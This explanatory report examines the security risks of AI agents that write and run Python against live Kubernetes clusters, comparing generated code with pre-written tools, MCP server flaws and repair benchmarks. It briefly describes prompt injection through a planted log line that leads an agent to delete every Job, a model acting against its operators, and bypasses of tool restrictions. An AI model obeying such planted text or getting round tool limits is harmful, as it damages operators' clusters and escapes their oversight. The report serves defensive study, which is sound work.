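# Security risks of AI-generated Python code run on a live Kubernetes cluster

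## Kubernetes, its API and the agents that write code for it

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications on a cluster, a group of machines that it manages as one system. People and programs inspect and change a cluster through a single interface, the Kubernetes API. For most of Kubernetes' history, engineers wrote the programs that use this interface and could review them before running them. Some teams now give part of this work to AI agents, some of which write a new Python program for a request and immediately run it on the live cluster. Such a program can restart a stuck service in seconds, but with enough access it can also delete a database or copy out passwords before anyone has read the code.

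### What a cluster holds

Kubernetes runs software in containers, packages that bundle a program with the files it needs. The smallest unit it deploys is a pod, one or more containers that share storage and a network. According to Kubernetes' *Workloads*, if one of the cluster's machines (a node) has a critical fault, the pods on it fail permanently, and the application recovers only when new pods replace them.

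People usually manage pods through other Kubernetes objects rather than one at a time. A Deployment records which containers an application needs and how many identical pods should run. A StatefulSet can match each pod with its own storage, which suits databases. A Job runs a task to completion and stops.

A Deployment describes a desired state, and programs called controllers make the cluster match it. They run in an endless loop, comparing the cluster's current state with the declared one and correcting any differences. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat. If a Deployment declares three pods and someone deletes one, a controller creates a replacement, so the deletion has little lasting effect. But if someone changes the declared number to zero, the controllers remove all three pods, because they don't check whether the number is a mistake.

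A ConfigMap holds an application's ordinary settings as pairs of names and values. A Secret does the same for passwords, tokens and keys, and pods can receive either kind as files or environment variables. The contents of a Secret look scrambled because they are encoded in base64, which Kubernetes' *Secrets* describes as "obscured but not secret". Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted unless an administrator turns encryption on.

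Data that must outlast a pod belongs on a persistent volume, storage that exists independently of any pod. A pod accesses the volume through a persistent volume claim, a request for storage of a certain size. A control loop binds each claim to one matching volume.

Most of these objects belong to a namespace, a named division of the cluster. Names have to be unique only within a namespace, so a Deployment called `web` can exist in both `shop` and `shop-test`, and a script that specifies the wrong namespace may still match an existing object. Nodes and persistent volumes don't belong to any namespace (Kubernetes, *Namespaces*).

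### One request, step by step

Take an online shop that runs as the Deployment `web` in the namespace `shop`, with two pods. Traffic is rising and an operator wants a third. In the official Python client, a library that turns function calls into API requests, the whole change looks like this:

```python
from kubernetes import client, config

config.load_incluster_config()
apps = client.AppsV1Api()
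apps.patch_namespaced_deployment_scale(
    name="web",
    namespace="shop",
    body={"spec": {"replicas": 3}},
)
```

The `load_incluster_config` call loads the credentials that Kubernetes placed in the pod where the script runs. The last call sends one HTTP request containing the Deployment's name and the new number. The library has no confirmation step. Requests from the command-line program kubectl and hand-written HTTP requests go to the same server, and Kubernetes' *Controlling Access to the Kubernetes API* describes how that server handles them.

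The API server first authenticates the caller. A script in a pod normally presents a token for a service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to processes in that pod. The server checks the token's signature against keys it trusts. If the check fails, the server rejects the request with status code 401. If it succeeds, the request proceeds under a user name that begins with `system:serviceaccount:`. Before version 1.22, pods received long-lived tokens. Current tokens expire automatically, so a stolen copy is useful for less time, but expiry does not limit what a script can do while its token is valid. The token also does not identify the code that uses it, so the server cannot distinguish a function that engineers reviewed last year from a script that a model wrote a second ago if both run in the same pod under the same account.

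The server then decides whether this identity may perform the requested action, a step called authorization. Most of this report's later questions about permissions concern role-based access control (RBAC). In RBAC, a Role lists permitted verbs, such as `get`, `list`, `patch` and `delete`, on kinds of resource within one namespace. A RoleBinding grants that Role to particular users or service accounts. The shop request needs a rule that allows `patch` on `deployments/scale`, and without one the server returns status code 403. ClusterRoles and ClusterRoleBindings do the same job across the whole cluster. The built-in role `cluster-admin` allows any action on any resource when granted cluster-wide.

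Some properties of RBAC matter a good deal when a model writes the requests. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that there are no "deny" rules, so an administrator cannot grant a broad role and then use a second role to remove some of its permissions. A wildcard in a rule also covers resource types added later. A rule can restrict some verbs to objects with particular names, but not `deletecollection`, which deletes many objects in one request. RBAC rules also cannot take the contents of a change into account, so an account that is allowed to scale the shop up to three pods can also scale it down to zero.

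The third stage, admission control, is the first to examine a request's contents. Software modules read the object the request would create or change, and can modify or reject the request. For example, a module could refuse any change that leaves `web` with no pods. A single rejection is final, whereas in a cluster with several authorization systems, approval from one is enough. Admission control applies to requests that create, modify, delete or connect to objects, but not to requests that only read them, so a script that lists every Secret in a namespace has to pass only the token check and the authorization decision.

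If the request gets this far, the API server validates the changed object and writes it to etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state. The Python call then returns without an error, although the third pod doesn't exist yet. According to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*, controllers act on objects asynchronously, after they are stored. The Deployment's controller raises the pod count on a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a set of pods at a given size. Another controller creates the pod, a scheduler assigns it to a node, and software on that node starts the containers. Any of these later steps can fail, for instance because no node has room, so a successful call shows only that the server accepted the instruction.

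Undoing the change takes another write. Deployments have a rollback feature, but according to Kubernetes' *Deployments* it restores only the pod template, not the number of pods, so whoever undoes the change has to know that there used to be two.

### How an AI agent acts on a cluster

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model inside a program that feeds it information about its surroundings, carries out actions it selects, or both. A June 2026 walkthrough from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, uses a failing pod as an example. A model alone gives a general explanation of what a crash loop usually means, while the agent reports that one named pod has restarted 14 times in the last hour because the cluster cannot fetch its container image. Many agents work in a repeating cycle in which the model selects an action, the program carries it out and adds the result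 to the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model selects the next action.

The cautious way to connect an agent to a cluster is to give it pre-written tools, which are functions with fixed code and named parameters. In the CNCF example, the model does not even choose which calls to make. Ordinary code reads the pods in a namespace, the last ten events and the last 20 log lines of any pod that is not running, then passes all of it to the model. The agent's service account has only the verbs `get` and `list`, so the API server will refuse any deletion under that account, whatever the model writes.

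Command lines let an agent do more. The model writes a kubectl command and the agent runs it in a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, but a shell can usually start other programs too. In *Code Mode* (2026), Matt Carey of the internet company Cloudflare calls this "a much broader attack surface" than an isolated environment for code. Cloudflare sells such environments, but the point holds regardless.

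With generated code, the model writes a whole program, which can include loops, conditions and any number of API calls, and the agent runs it. The research system KubeIntellect does this in Python when none of its existing tools fits a request. Each call still passes through the API server's checks, but people no longer decide in advance which calls the program makes, in what order, or how many times.

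### Why developers let models write code

The size of modern APIs is one reason. Cloudflare's own has over 2,500 endpoints, the separate operations that a program can call. An agent with one tool for each endpoint would need a description of every tool in its context. Carey puts the total at 1.17 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more than the most advanced models could hold when he wrote in February 2026. Cloudflare's alternative, which it calls "search and execute", has two tools and takes up about 1,000 tokens.

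To use `search`, the model writes a short JavaScript program that filters a machine-readable description of the API and returns only the matching entries. To use `execute`, it writes a program that calls the operations it has found. In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. The model searches for firewall rule endpoints, looks up the permitted values for one of them, lists the current rules and fetches their settings. This takes four tool calls, and the full API description never enters the model's context.

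The same approach suits Kubernetes because its API is large and administrators can add their own resource types, so no fixed set of tools will fit every cluster. However, Carey's token counts come from Cloudflare's API, so they give little indication of exactly how many tokens the approach would save on Kubernetes.

Code can also do many steps in one run, including waits, conditions and retries. An agent with single-purpose tools has to return to the model after every call, even to decide whether to wait another five seconds. The developer Misha Mekhanov applied this to Kubernetes troubleshooting in *Evicting MCP tool calls from your Kubernetes cluster*, using JavaScript rather than Python. Finding the fault in a failed pod used to take him about a million tokens over eight to ten tool calls. With generated code, similar investigations took 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. The figures come from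 his own debugging sessions, without a controlled comparison, but a reduction is expected when a script reads 500 pods and returns only the broken one.

The remaining reason, also present in that example, is to keep intermediate data out of the model's context. *Code execution with MCP* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a 10,000-row spreadsheet of which only five rows reach the model. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) In another of its examples, loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them cuts the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Smaller contexts cost less, and the model has fewer chances to make copying errors when it does not have to copy long data from one call to the next. Keeping data out of the context can also improve privacy. For example, a script could check whether two Secrets hold the same password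 without sending either one to the company that runs the model, but only if the script, which the model writes, does not print them.

Advocates of generated code acknowledge its drawbacks. Anthropic says it requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need. Mekhanov recommends generated code for diagnosis but doubts that it suits making changes, because when one script deletes several things in a single run, nobody can approve each deletion separately. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* warns that "Code execution does not replace authorization". The server's `execute` tool has no built-in approval step for individual requests, so developers must add their own. The server truncates the final output if it is too long, but by then all the API calls behind it have already been made.

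Cloudflare's design also keeps the access token outside the environment where the generated code runs. The code calls a function to make requests and never handles the token itself. The Python script for the shop loads its token directly, so an agent that runs generated Python this way has the flexibility of Cloudflare's design but lacks one of its main protections.

### Buggy, manipulated and malicious code

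Generated code can do harm for different reasons. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete the finished Jobs in the namespace `shop`, and the agent might write a script that also deletes the running ones.

The code may contain a bug that nobody intended. In this case, the model wrote code for the user's task but left out the check for completion.

Manipulated code comes from a model that has followed instructions planted in its input. For example, the agent might read the log of a failed Job before writing the script, and an attacker might have added a sentence to that log describing the deletion of every Job as part of the clean-up procedure. This technique is called prompt injection. The resulting script correctly carries out the attacker's instruction instead of the user's request.

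Code is malicious when whoever requests, writes or alters it intends harm. That may be a user who wants to sabotage a colleague's work and describes the task as a clean-up, an intruder who edits a script the agent has saved for reuse, or the model itself, if it acts against the wishes of the people it works for.

One script can belong to more than one of these classes. An attacker might plant an instruction in a log entry to stop a single Job, and the model might respond with code whose filter is so broad that it deletes every Job. That code is both manipulated and buggy. A hostile user might also find a careless function among the agent's saved scripts and call it on purpose.

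The script may be identical in all of these cases, and so may its requests to the API server, which accepts or refuses them regardless of anyone's intentions. The cause matters more for checks made before the script reaches the live cluster. A trial run on a test cluster may well expose a forgotten condition, but an attacker who expects the trial can write code that does nothing harmful until it is over.

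## How generated code differs from pre-written tools

KubeIntellect, a research system from the University of Bologna, has pre-written tools and writes Python when none of them fits a request, which makes it convenient for comparing the two approaches. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini (2025) presented it as a way to manage a whole cluster in ordinary language, including deletions and commands inside running containers.

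### From a request to a saved tool

A language model screens each request and rejects those outside the system's scope. A supervisor, also a language model, passes the rest to agents that specialise in logs, metrics, permissions, deletion and other areas. Each agent has pre-written tools, such as `get_pod_logs`, `scale_deployment` and `delete_pod`, which the developers coded by hand and tested. Requests that match no tool go to the Code Generator.

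KubeIntellect's *AI-Powered Kubernetes Debugging & Management* gives an example of such a request: "Show me pods sorted by restart count across all namespaces". The Code Generator sends the request to a model, along with information about the cluster and the memory of earlier steps. The model then writes a complete Python script, with imports and error handling, around a single function that must return its result as JSON.

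The system then runs the script in a Python REPL, which executes code as soon as it arrives. This test run catches syntax errors, missing libraries and crashes. In the project's later documentation, user approval comes before this run.

A separate stage checks that the output is valid JSON with the expected fields, that it matches the request and that nothing in it suggests forbidden behaviour. This took three milliseconds on average in the researchers' tests, while the stages that call a language model took several seconds each, so the comparison with the request must have been done by simple code. A function that sorted the pods by age instead of restarts could probably pass, as long as its output had the expected fields.

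If the script passes, a model writes its metadata (a name, a description and a parameter schema). Registration then appends the function to a Python file and adds it to the system's list of tools, where other agents can use it immediately. In the example, the new tool is `list_pods_by_restart_count`. If any stage fails, a failure handler logs the problem, saves the model's inputs and outputs for later analysis, and may start another attempt.

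Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini sent the system 200 requests, of which 77 reached the Code Generator. It wrote and ran 117 scripts for these requests and registered 63 as tools, so the other 54 ran without becoming tools. Writing a script took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.11 seconds for a call to an existing tool.

A registered tool falls between generated code and pre-written tools. Its code no longer changes from one request to the next, but a model wrote it and only the user in the chat had to review it. The developers can also move a generated tool into the permanent codebase through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before accepting.

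KubeIntellect's developers call the Code Generator "the highest-risk component" of the system because it runs new code directly against the Kubernetes API. Other parts of the system can also call that API, and some of the hand-written tools delete resources, but the Code Generator can use more of the API.

### What each approach can reach

An agent that can act only through reviewed tools is limited to requests that those tools can form and that RBAC permits for the agent's service account. The API server rejects any request that RBAC does not permit.

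Pre-written tools limit an agent to the operations they expose. Generated code doesn't have this limit, because a script can form any request that the Python client supports. The agent can therefore attempt any operation its Kubernetes permissions allow. Admission control may still reject some writes, whether they come from a tool or a script.

KubeIntellect's test cluster had 18 namespaces, 170 pods, 71 Deployments and 124 Secrets. Suppose a service account on this cluster can read logs and Secrets, and can list, change and delete Deployments, in every namespace. (These are not the permissions the researchers used.) An agent using this account has one tool, `get_pod_logs`, which takes a namespace and a pod name.

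The model can choose any namespace and pod name, but each call only reads one pod's log. An attacker who manipulates the model can at most use this tool to read all 170 pods' logs. That could be a serious leak if an application logs passwords, but the attacker cannot use the tool to delete a Deployment.

If the same agent can run generated Python under the same account, a script can list the 71 Deployments across all 18 namespaces and delete each one in a loop. It can also fetch all 124 Secrets, including their contents, with a single list request. The account already had these permissions, but the log tool provided no way to use them.

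| | Log tool | Generated script |
|---|---|---|
| 170 pods | Reads one pod's log per call | Reads every log in one run |
| 71 Deployments | No access | Lists, changes or deletes all of them |
| 124 Secrets | No access | Reads all of them |
| The Python process | Uses only what its fixed code needs | Uses any file, variable or network address within the process's reach |

The last row lies outside P because RBAC governs only requests to the Kubernetes API. The 2025 paper describes a sandbox that limits file access, network connections and running time. But according to the project's later security documentation, the REPL runs inside KubeIntellect's own process and "is not a container or sandbox". Python code can inspect and replace objects in its own process, so a script could in principle read the application's database password or change a function that the hand-written tools rely on.

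T can also be narrower than anything RBAC can express. For example, a scaling tool can reject requests for zero replicas with one line of code, but that line checks only requests that pass through the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), which proposes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, puts the same rule into admission control. There, the rule still applies if an agent bypasses its tools and calls the API with a stolen token.

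Generated code also combines requests differently. An agent with several tools can call them repeatedly and in any order, but the program around the model regains control after each call and can count the calls, request human input or stop. A script runs from beginning to end without that pause, and it can use the result of one request to build the next before that result reaches the model or a person.

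A model can combine operations freely in code while its reach stays at P ∩ T rather than all of P. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a file format for listing the API operations an agent may use. The model writes JavaScript that can loop, filter and combine results, but it can call only the operations in the file. A reviewer who has read the whole file therefore knows every endpoint the code can contact, though not how often or in what order.

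Dunkel's examples come from web services, not Kubernetes, and the limit depends on a JavaScript sandbox. He leaves open how well that sandbox withstands hostile code. Still, the design shows that KubeIntellect's Code Generator can do so much because its scripts get the whole Kubernetes client. A narrower library with a few dozen permitted functions was possible, but some of the 77 unmatched requests would then have gone unanswered.

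### Review, testing and records

Engineers review a pre-written tool before anyone uses it and again when its code changes, but every newly generated script needs its own review. In KubeIntellect's tests, nearly two in five requests fell outside the existing tools, and each of those requests led to at least one new program. Saving the scripts for reuse reduces the review work over time. The reviewer is also a user waiting for an answer, rather than an engineer with time to read the code. KubeIntellect's interface is for people who don't need to know kubectl or the structure of the Kubernetes API, yet they have to judge Python code that calls that API.

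Pre-written tools are also easier to repeat. Calling `scale_deployment` with the same name and number next month sends the same request. A model given the same task again may write a different script because, as Podala Narasimha points out, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything that enters its context. Even a new log line or a model update can change the script. This makes faults harder to reproduce, and anyone who investigates one needs the exact script that ran. Registration solves most of this problem for later uses, but it also repeats any bug in the saved code.

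Developers can also test a pre-written tool before release, trying it on an empty namespace, a missing pod and a much larger cluster than their own. A new KubeIntellect script gets one run, on whatever the cluster contains at the time. If every Job in `shop` has finished, the clean-up script that should delete only finished Jobs but lacks the check for completion does exactly what the user asked. The fault shows only when a Job is still running, possibly weeks after the script has joined the list of tools.

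Testing a pre-written tool covers the function's code but does not make the model's choice of function and parameters any more reliable. Even a perfectly tested `delete_pod` will delete the wrong pod if the model supplies the wrong name.

Tools and generated scripts both leave records, but a script's records take more work to interpret. The API server can keep an audit log of the account, action and object of each request, and its entries look alike whether a tool or a script sent the request. The agent's own log is more informative for tools, since an entry such as `scale_deployment`, `web`, 3 records the intended action in a searchable form. For generated code, the entry is a whole program, which an investigator has to match with the API server's entries to find out which branches ran and how often each loop repeated.

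Dunkel describes the same difficulty for JavaScript agents, where approval screens and monitoring software built for single tool calls have to be adapted to record the calls inside a script. No change to those records will capture actions outside the API. For example, if a script reads a password from its process and sends it to another server, the Kubernetes audit log has no entry for either step.

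The main difference between approving tool calls and approving a script is how much each approval covers. If a tool deletes one Deployment per call and each call needs approval, deleting all 71 Deployments takes 71 approvals. This is tedious, and people may stop reading the requests, but anyone who notices the mistake after the third deletion can stop before the other 68 are deleted. A single approval of a script covers the whole loop, which is why Mekhanov doubted that generated code is suitable for making changes to a cluster.

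A user who approves a generated script may not know how many objects it will delete, because the script can select them by a rule whose matches depend on the cluster's state at run time. Suppose the script deletes every Deployment that has no working pods. Two Deployments fit that description when the user reads the code, but thirty might if a machine fails a minute later.

Some pre-written tools can also delete many objects in one call, including KubeIntellect's `cleanup_jobs` and `delete_namespace_resources`, but their reviewers knew this in advance and could have added a limit or a preview. Counting approvals is therefore a poor way to compare systems unless one also knows how many objects a single approved call can affect.

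### When tools do more than their reviewers intended

So far we have treated T as a fixed set of tools that everyone knows. Real tool sets are less clearly defined, and many of the tools are powerful. According to an analysis of 177,436 agent tools cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. The paper also quotes a warning from the specification of the tool standard MCP that "tools represent arbitrary code execution".

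The clearest Kubernetes example is CVE-2026-46519, a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, an open-source program that offers Kubernetes tools to agents through MCP. Operators could restrict the server to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a list of their own. According to the CVE Program's *mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (2026), the server applied these restrictions when a client listed the available tools but not when it called one, so a client that knew a forbidden tool's name could still use it. The record describes the control as "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

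Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security discovered the flaw. CIRCL's *MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026) records that the project's advisory, GHSA-cr22-wjx7-2w6m, appeared on GitHub on 21 May 2026. The CVE entry followed on 11 June. *MCP Server Kubernetes*, from the security company Corgea, reproduces the advisory's text. In tests on a live cluster, all three kinds of restriction removed the deletion tool from the list, but a direct call to it still deleted a pod each time. Version 3.6.0 fixes this by applying the same filter before it runs a tool.

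Operators believed they had reduced T to a few harmless requests, but T had not changed. P had not changed either, so the possible damage depended entirely on the service account. With `cluster-admin`, which the advisory describes as common in development and staging environments, any client that could reach the server could take over the cluster. An access token for the server did not help, because it controlled who could connect and not which tools they could call.

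Limits on a service account's permissions still apply if the tool server omits a check. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent for diagnosing Kubernetes incidents that has a tool for fetching any kind of object, but a service account that can only read. The agent therefore cannot change the cluster "regardless of its reasoning". Generated Python run under the same account could not change it either, unless the script found other credentials. The agent can still read everything the account can, so the account's read permissions also need care.

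Another Kubernetes tool server, mcp-kubernetes-server, has switches that disable writing and deletion. According to an advisory from the software company GitLab, the server checked only the first word of a command to decide whether it changed anything, so an attacker could add a deletion after a harmless command. The reviewed function accepted text that could contain more than one instruction, so T was much larger than it appeared from the switches.

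Free text also caused trouble in mcp-server-kubernetes after the first repair. A separate GitLab advisory describes a flaw, addressed in version 3.7.0, that let an attacker make a reviewed tool send its requests, with the operator's token attached, to a server the attacker controlled. Whoever holds the token can then use all of P without any tool. In July 2026, Cal-CSIC's *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, warned of another flaw in how the program handled a command's arguments.

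*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that tools take typed parameters instead of free text. A tool that accepts a namespace, a name and a whole number between 1 and 10 makes it hard to hide a second command in the input, and it gives a reviewer specific values to check.

Some pre-written tools are deliberately broad. PolicyLayer's *Kubernetes Tools*, a vendor's list of 22 tools in a Kubernetes MCP server, includes `kubectl_generic`, described as "Execute any kubectl command". It counts as a pre-written tool because people wrote and reviewed it, but kubectl covers most of the Kubernetes API, so T comes close to P. The agent in the earlier example could use `kubectl_generic` to delete the Deployments and read the Secrets almost as easily as with a script.

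The remaining difference is smaller but still useful. The model sends one command at a time, so the program around it can inspect, record or refuse each one. The command also cannot access the Python process's memory. But one command can affect many objects, because kubectl can select them by label (a tag that users attach to objects) as well as by name.

T can also change after the review. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all programs that connect models to MCP servers accept new tools automatically. If the operator of a remote server adds a deletion tool in an update, the agent can use it without anyone's approval. The paper's example concerns code repositories, but a remote Kubernetes tool server could change in the same way.

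Pre-written tools have an advantage once someone finds a flaw. A flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes affects everyone who runs that version, but it gets a CVE number, a public warning and a fix that all of them can install. A faulty generated script may exist on only one cluster, so other operators may never hear about it. If the model tends to make that mistake, it may write the same flaw again elsewhere.

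### KubeIntellect's second version

KubeIntellect has since moved away from generated Python. The home page of V2, the 2026 version, lists three tools: `run_kubectl`, which runs kubectl commands, and two that query metrics and logs. It labels V1 "legacy". V1's code, including its dynamic tool generation, remains available on a separate branch, according to KubeIntellect's *AI-powered Kubernetes management*.

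`run_kubectl` resembles the tools that accept any command, but with some added limits. KubeIntellect's *Security Model* explains that the program starts kubectl directly, without a shell, and rejects symbols that could chain commands together. It also blocks some resources and namespaces, and requires separate approval for each write command. The agent still has a large T, as in V1, but it can no longer run a Python loop over the cluster or use a generated script to access the application's memory.

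V2 also loses some of the convenience of code. It cuts off each command's output at 8,000 characters. A plain list of the test cluster's 170 pods, at roughly 90 characters a line, would be about 15,000 characters long. V1's `list_pods_by_restart_count` could read the whole list and return only the pods at the top. In V2, the model has to find a command whose output is short enough or list the pods one namespace at a time.

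Neither V2's home page nor its package page gives a reason for the change. The closest explanation is in the 2025 paper, where Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini list the dangers of the Python REPL, including leaked data, exhausted resources and malicious code that persists. They suggest replacing free-form code with "predefined commands and templates" to give attackers fewer openings, which would fit a move to kubectl for security reasons.

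But the same pages also report that runs were too slow when complex requests went to the Code Generator, and they recommend comparing the cost and reliability of generated code and ready-made tools. V2 also replaced the chat interface and the arrangement of agents, so the developers may have dropped the Code Generator as part of a general rewrite. They may have done so for security, for speed, or to have less code to maintain, and their published explanations don't make clear which.

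## Buggy code: wrong calls, wrong scope and test runs that change the cluster

Most of the damage from wrong calls occurs when a model's script calls a real function with the wrong arguments. The API server usually carries out the request and returns a normal response, whereas a call to a function that doesn't exist crashes the script and someone notices.

### Errors that stop the script

To scale the Deployment `web`, a model might write `apps.scale_deployment(...)`, a plausible name that doesn't exist in the official Python client. Python raises an `AttributeError` at that line and sends nothing to the cluster. An invented class fails in the same way, and a misspelled Deployment name returns a 404. The error message shows where the fault is, so the model can often correct it on the next attempt. A program can also catch many invented names before the script runs.

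Python looks up a method only when it reaches the line that uses it. If a script deletes an old Deployment on line 10 and calls an invented method to create the replacement on line 14, the crash will be obvious, but the old Deployment will already be gone.

Invented field names are harder to notice. If a script sends a change as a plain dictionary and writes `replica` instead of `replicas`, the API server by default drops the unknown field, adds a warning to its response and accepts the rest. The number of pods stays the same, and the Python call returns without an error.

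### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

If a user types "delete the finished Jobs" without naming a namespace, the model has to choose one. It may pick `default`, which many code examples use, and delete Jobs the user didn't mean. Or it may call a method ending in `_for_all_namespaces` and delete every team's finished Jobs.

A script can also connect to the wrong cluster. An engineer's laptop often has one configuration file with credentials for several clusters, and `load_kube_config()` uses whichever one the file marks as current, unless the script names another. Test and production clusters tend to have the same namespaces and Deployment names, so a script meant for the test cluster may run in production without failing on a missing object. The shop script avoids this by loading the credentials of the pod it runs in, which belong to that pod's cluster.

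Many calls choose objects by label. The selector `app=web` matches objects with that label, but an empty selector matches every object of the requested kind. In the Python client, leaving out the selector, passing `None` and passing an empty string all have this effect. The mistake is like running a SQL `DELETE` statement without a `WHERE` clause.

Two similar methods, patch and replace, treat missing fields differently. Suppose a ConfigMap holds twenty settings and a user wants to change the log level. A patch that contains only the log level leaves the other nineteen settings unchanged. A replace with the same data removes them, because it swaps the whole stored object for the one in the request. But a patch that gives only one start-up argument for a container also removes any others.

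Scripts can also act on outdated information. Every object has a resource version that changes with each write. If a script reads an object, edits it and sends it back with the old version, the server rejects the request with status code 409 when someone else has changed the object in the meantime. But if the script sends a new object without the version, the server will generally overwrite the existing one, including any changes a colleague made seconds earlier.

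Deletions have a similar problem because a delete request identifies an object by name. A script might list the finished Jobs and start deleting them while a colleague removes one and starts a new Job under the same name. The script then deletes the new Job. Making the delete request conditional on the old Job's unique ID would prevent this, but the API doesn't require it.

A script that requests a long list in pages can miss items if it doesn't fetch every page. On KubeIntellect's test cluster of 170 pods, a request for 100 pods returns the first 100 and a token for fetching the rest. A script that ignores the token misses 70 pods. In a status report, this only makes the count wrong, but a script that deletes every ConfigMap not used by a listed pod would also delete those used only by the 70 missing pods.

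### A clean-up with an empty selector

Suppose each release of the shop leaves some Jobs behind, and a ConfigMap called `release-info` records the previous release's label, such as `release=41`. A user asks the agent to delete that release's Jobs, and the model writes this:

```python
import json
from kubernetes import client, config

config.load_incluster_config()
core = client.CoreV1Api()
batch = client.BatchV1Api()

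try:
    info = core.read_namespaced_config_map("release-info", "shop").data
    selector = info.get("previous", "")
    batch.delete_collection_namespaced_job(
        namespace="shop",
        label_selector=selector,
        propagation_policy="Background",
    )
except Exception:
    pass

print(json.dumps({"status": "success", "data": "Old Jobs deleted"}))
```

If the ConfigMap has an entry called `previous`, the script deletes the Jobs of release 41 and the pods they started. If a colleague has renamed the entry to `previous_release`, the `get` call returns the empty string that the model set as the default, without raising an error. The selector is then empty, and the request deletes every Job in `shop`, including those still running. RBAC treats the two requests alike because they use the same verb on the same kind of object in the same namespace.

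The exception handler hides a different failure. If the service account isn't allowed to delete Jobs in bulk, the server returns status code 403 and the client raises an exception. The handler discards it, and the last line runs anyway.

| Situation | Jobs deleted | Status the script prints |
|---|---|---|
| The entry `previous` exists | Those of release 41 | success |
| A colleague renamed the entry | Every Job in `shop` | success |
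| The account lacks permission | None | success |

Stopping when `selector` is empty would prevent the mass deletion, and printing the exception would reveal the missing permission. Both changes are short, but the model has to generate them on its own. KubeIntellect's prompt asks for robust exception handling and a JSON result with a status field, and this script appears to have both.

### Test runs and unfinished loops

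KubeIntellect tests a new script by running it. This is reasonable for `list_pods_by_restart_count`, which only reads. But if a script deletes Jobs, a test run against the live API deletes the Jobs.

A sandbox can limit what a script does to the machine it runs on, but it can't undo a request that the API server has accepted. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini nevertheless write that running the code in a sandbox "prevents unintentional side effects". Cutting the script off from the server protects the cluster, but the script then fails at its first API call, so little of it gets tested. KubeIntellect checks for unwanted side effects, but only after the run, by looking at the script's output. Kubernetes also offers dry runs, which process a write without storing it, but a script has to request one for each call.

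Retries make this worse, because each run starts from the cluster as the previous run left it. Suppose a user wants two more pods for `web`, which has two. The script reads the current number, adds two, writes four and then crashes while formatting its output. The next attempt reads four and writes six. A script that set the number to four would be safe to repeat.

A script can also stop partway through its changes because of a bug, a lost connection or the sandbox's time limit. Kubernetes applies a change to a single object completely or not at all, but its API has no transaction that covers several objects. If a loop over 71 Deployments stops after 30, those 30 keep the new setting and the other 41 keep the old one. A bulk deletion can also stop partway, because the server deletes the matching objects individually.

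Making calls in the wrong order can lose data. Kubernetes has no rename operation, so a script that "renames" a ConfigMap has to create a copy and delete the original. If it deletes the original first and the server rejects the copy, perhaps because the new name contains a capital letter, the settings exist only in the script's memory and are lost when the script ends, unless someone has a backup.

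### What KubeIntellect's evaluation measured

Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini report a 93% success rate for creating tools, but their counts give 82%. Of the 77 requests that reached the Code Generator, 63 led to a registered tool and 14 failed after three retries. The 93% matches the share of all 200 requests that did not end in one of these failures, but 123 of those requests never reached the Code Generator.

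Most of the successful scripts probably passed on the first attempt. If each failed request used three scripts, the failures account for 42 of the 117 scripts the system ran. The other 75 scripts produced 63 tools, so at least 51 of those tools needed only one script. The researchers say they later resolved the 14 failures by improving the prompts and the registration process. The system used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often they would fail.

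However, the checks covered only a script's errors and output, so a script that deleted the right Jobs and three others could have passed. The published results don't compare the cluster before and after each run, and they don't separate read-only tools from tools that make changes.

The results reflect users' input as well as the model's performance. The system asked for clarification at the start of 40 requests, and 118 agent responses led to further questions or approval steps. Some users may have caught mistakes at these points, so an agent running unattended might do worse.

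### How often agents make harmful or unneeded changes

Several benchmarks from 2026 check what happens to a cluster after an agent acts, but this kind of evidence is still fairly thin. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 sources in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found much better support for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that change systems.

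The benchmarks below show how well models choose what to change and when to stop, but not how often they misuse the Python client, because none measures generated Python separately. The agents mostly ran commands or called tools, and could usually look at one result before choosing the next step. A model can't do this when its script makes all its changes in one run, although it can write checks into the script.

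*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 failure scenarios to diagnose and repair on live Kubernetes clusters. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Stratus, an agent built for operations work, with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The repair rate ranged from 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances.

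Agents fixed the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs with a wrong diagnosis, partly because they kept trying things until the fault went away. Without added disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before the next, but a generated script can do so only if the model writes the code for it. The benchmark tests whether the system recovers, so a run can pass even if it leaves unneeded changes behind.

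*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used stricter rules. To pass, an agent had to restore a service under continuing traffic with a lasting fix, and make only changes on a permitted list. The paper tested ten models on 20 repair tasks in an online shop, a business management system and a chat service, and recorded 3,000 runs. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

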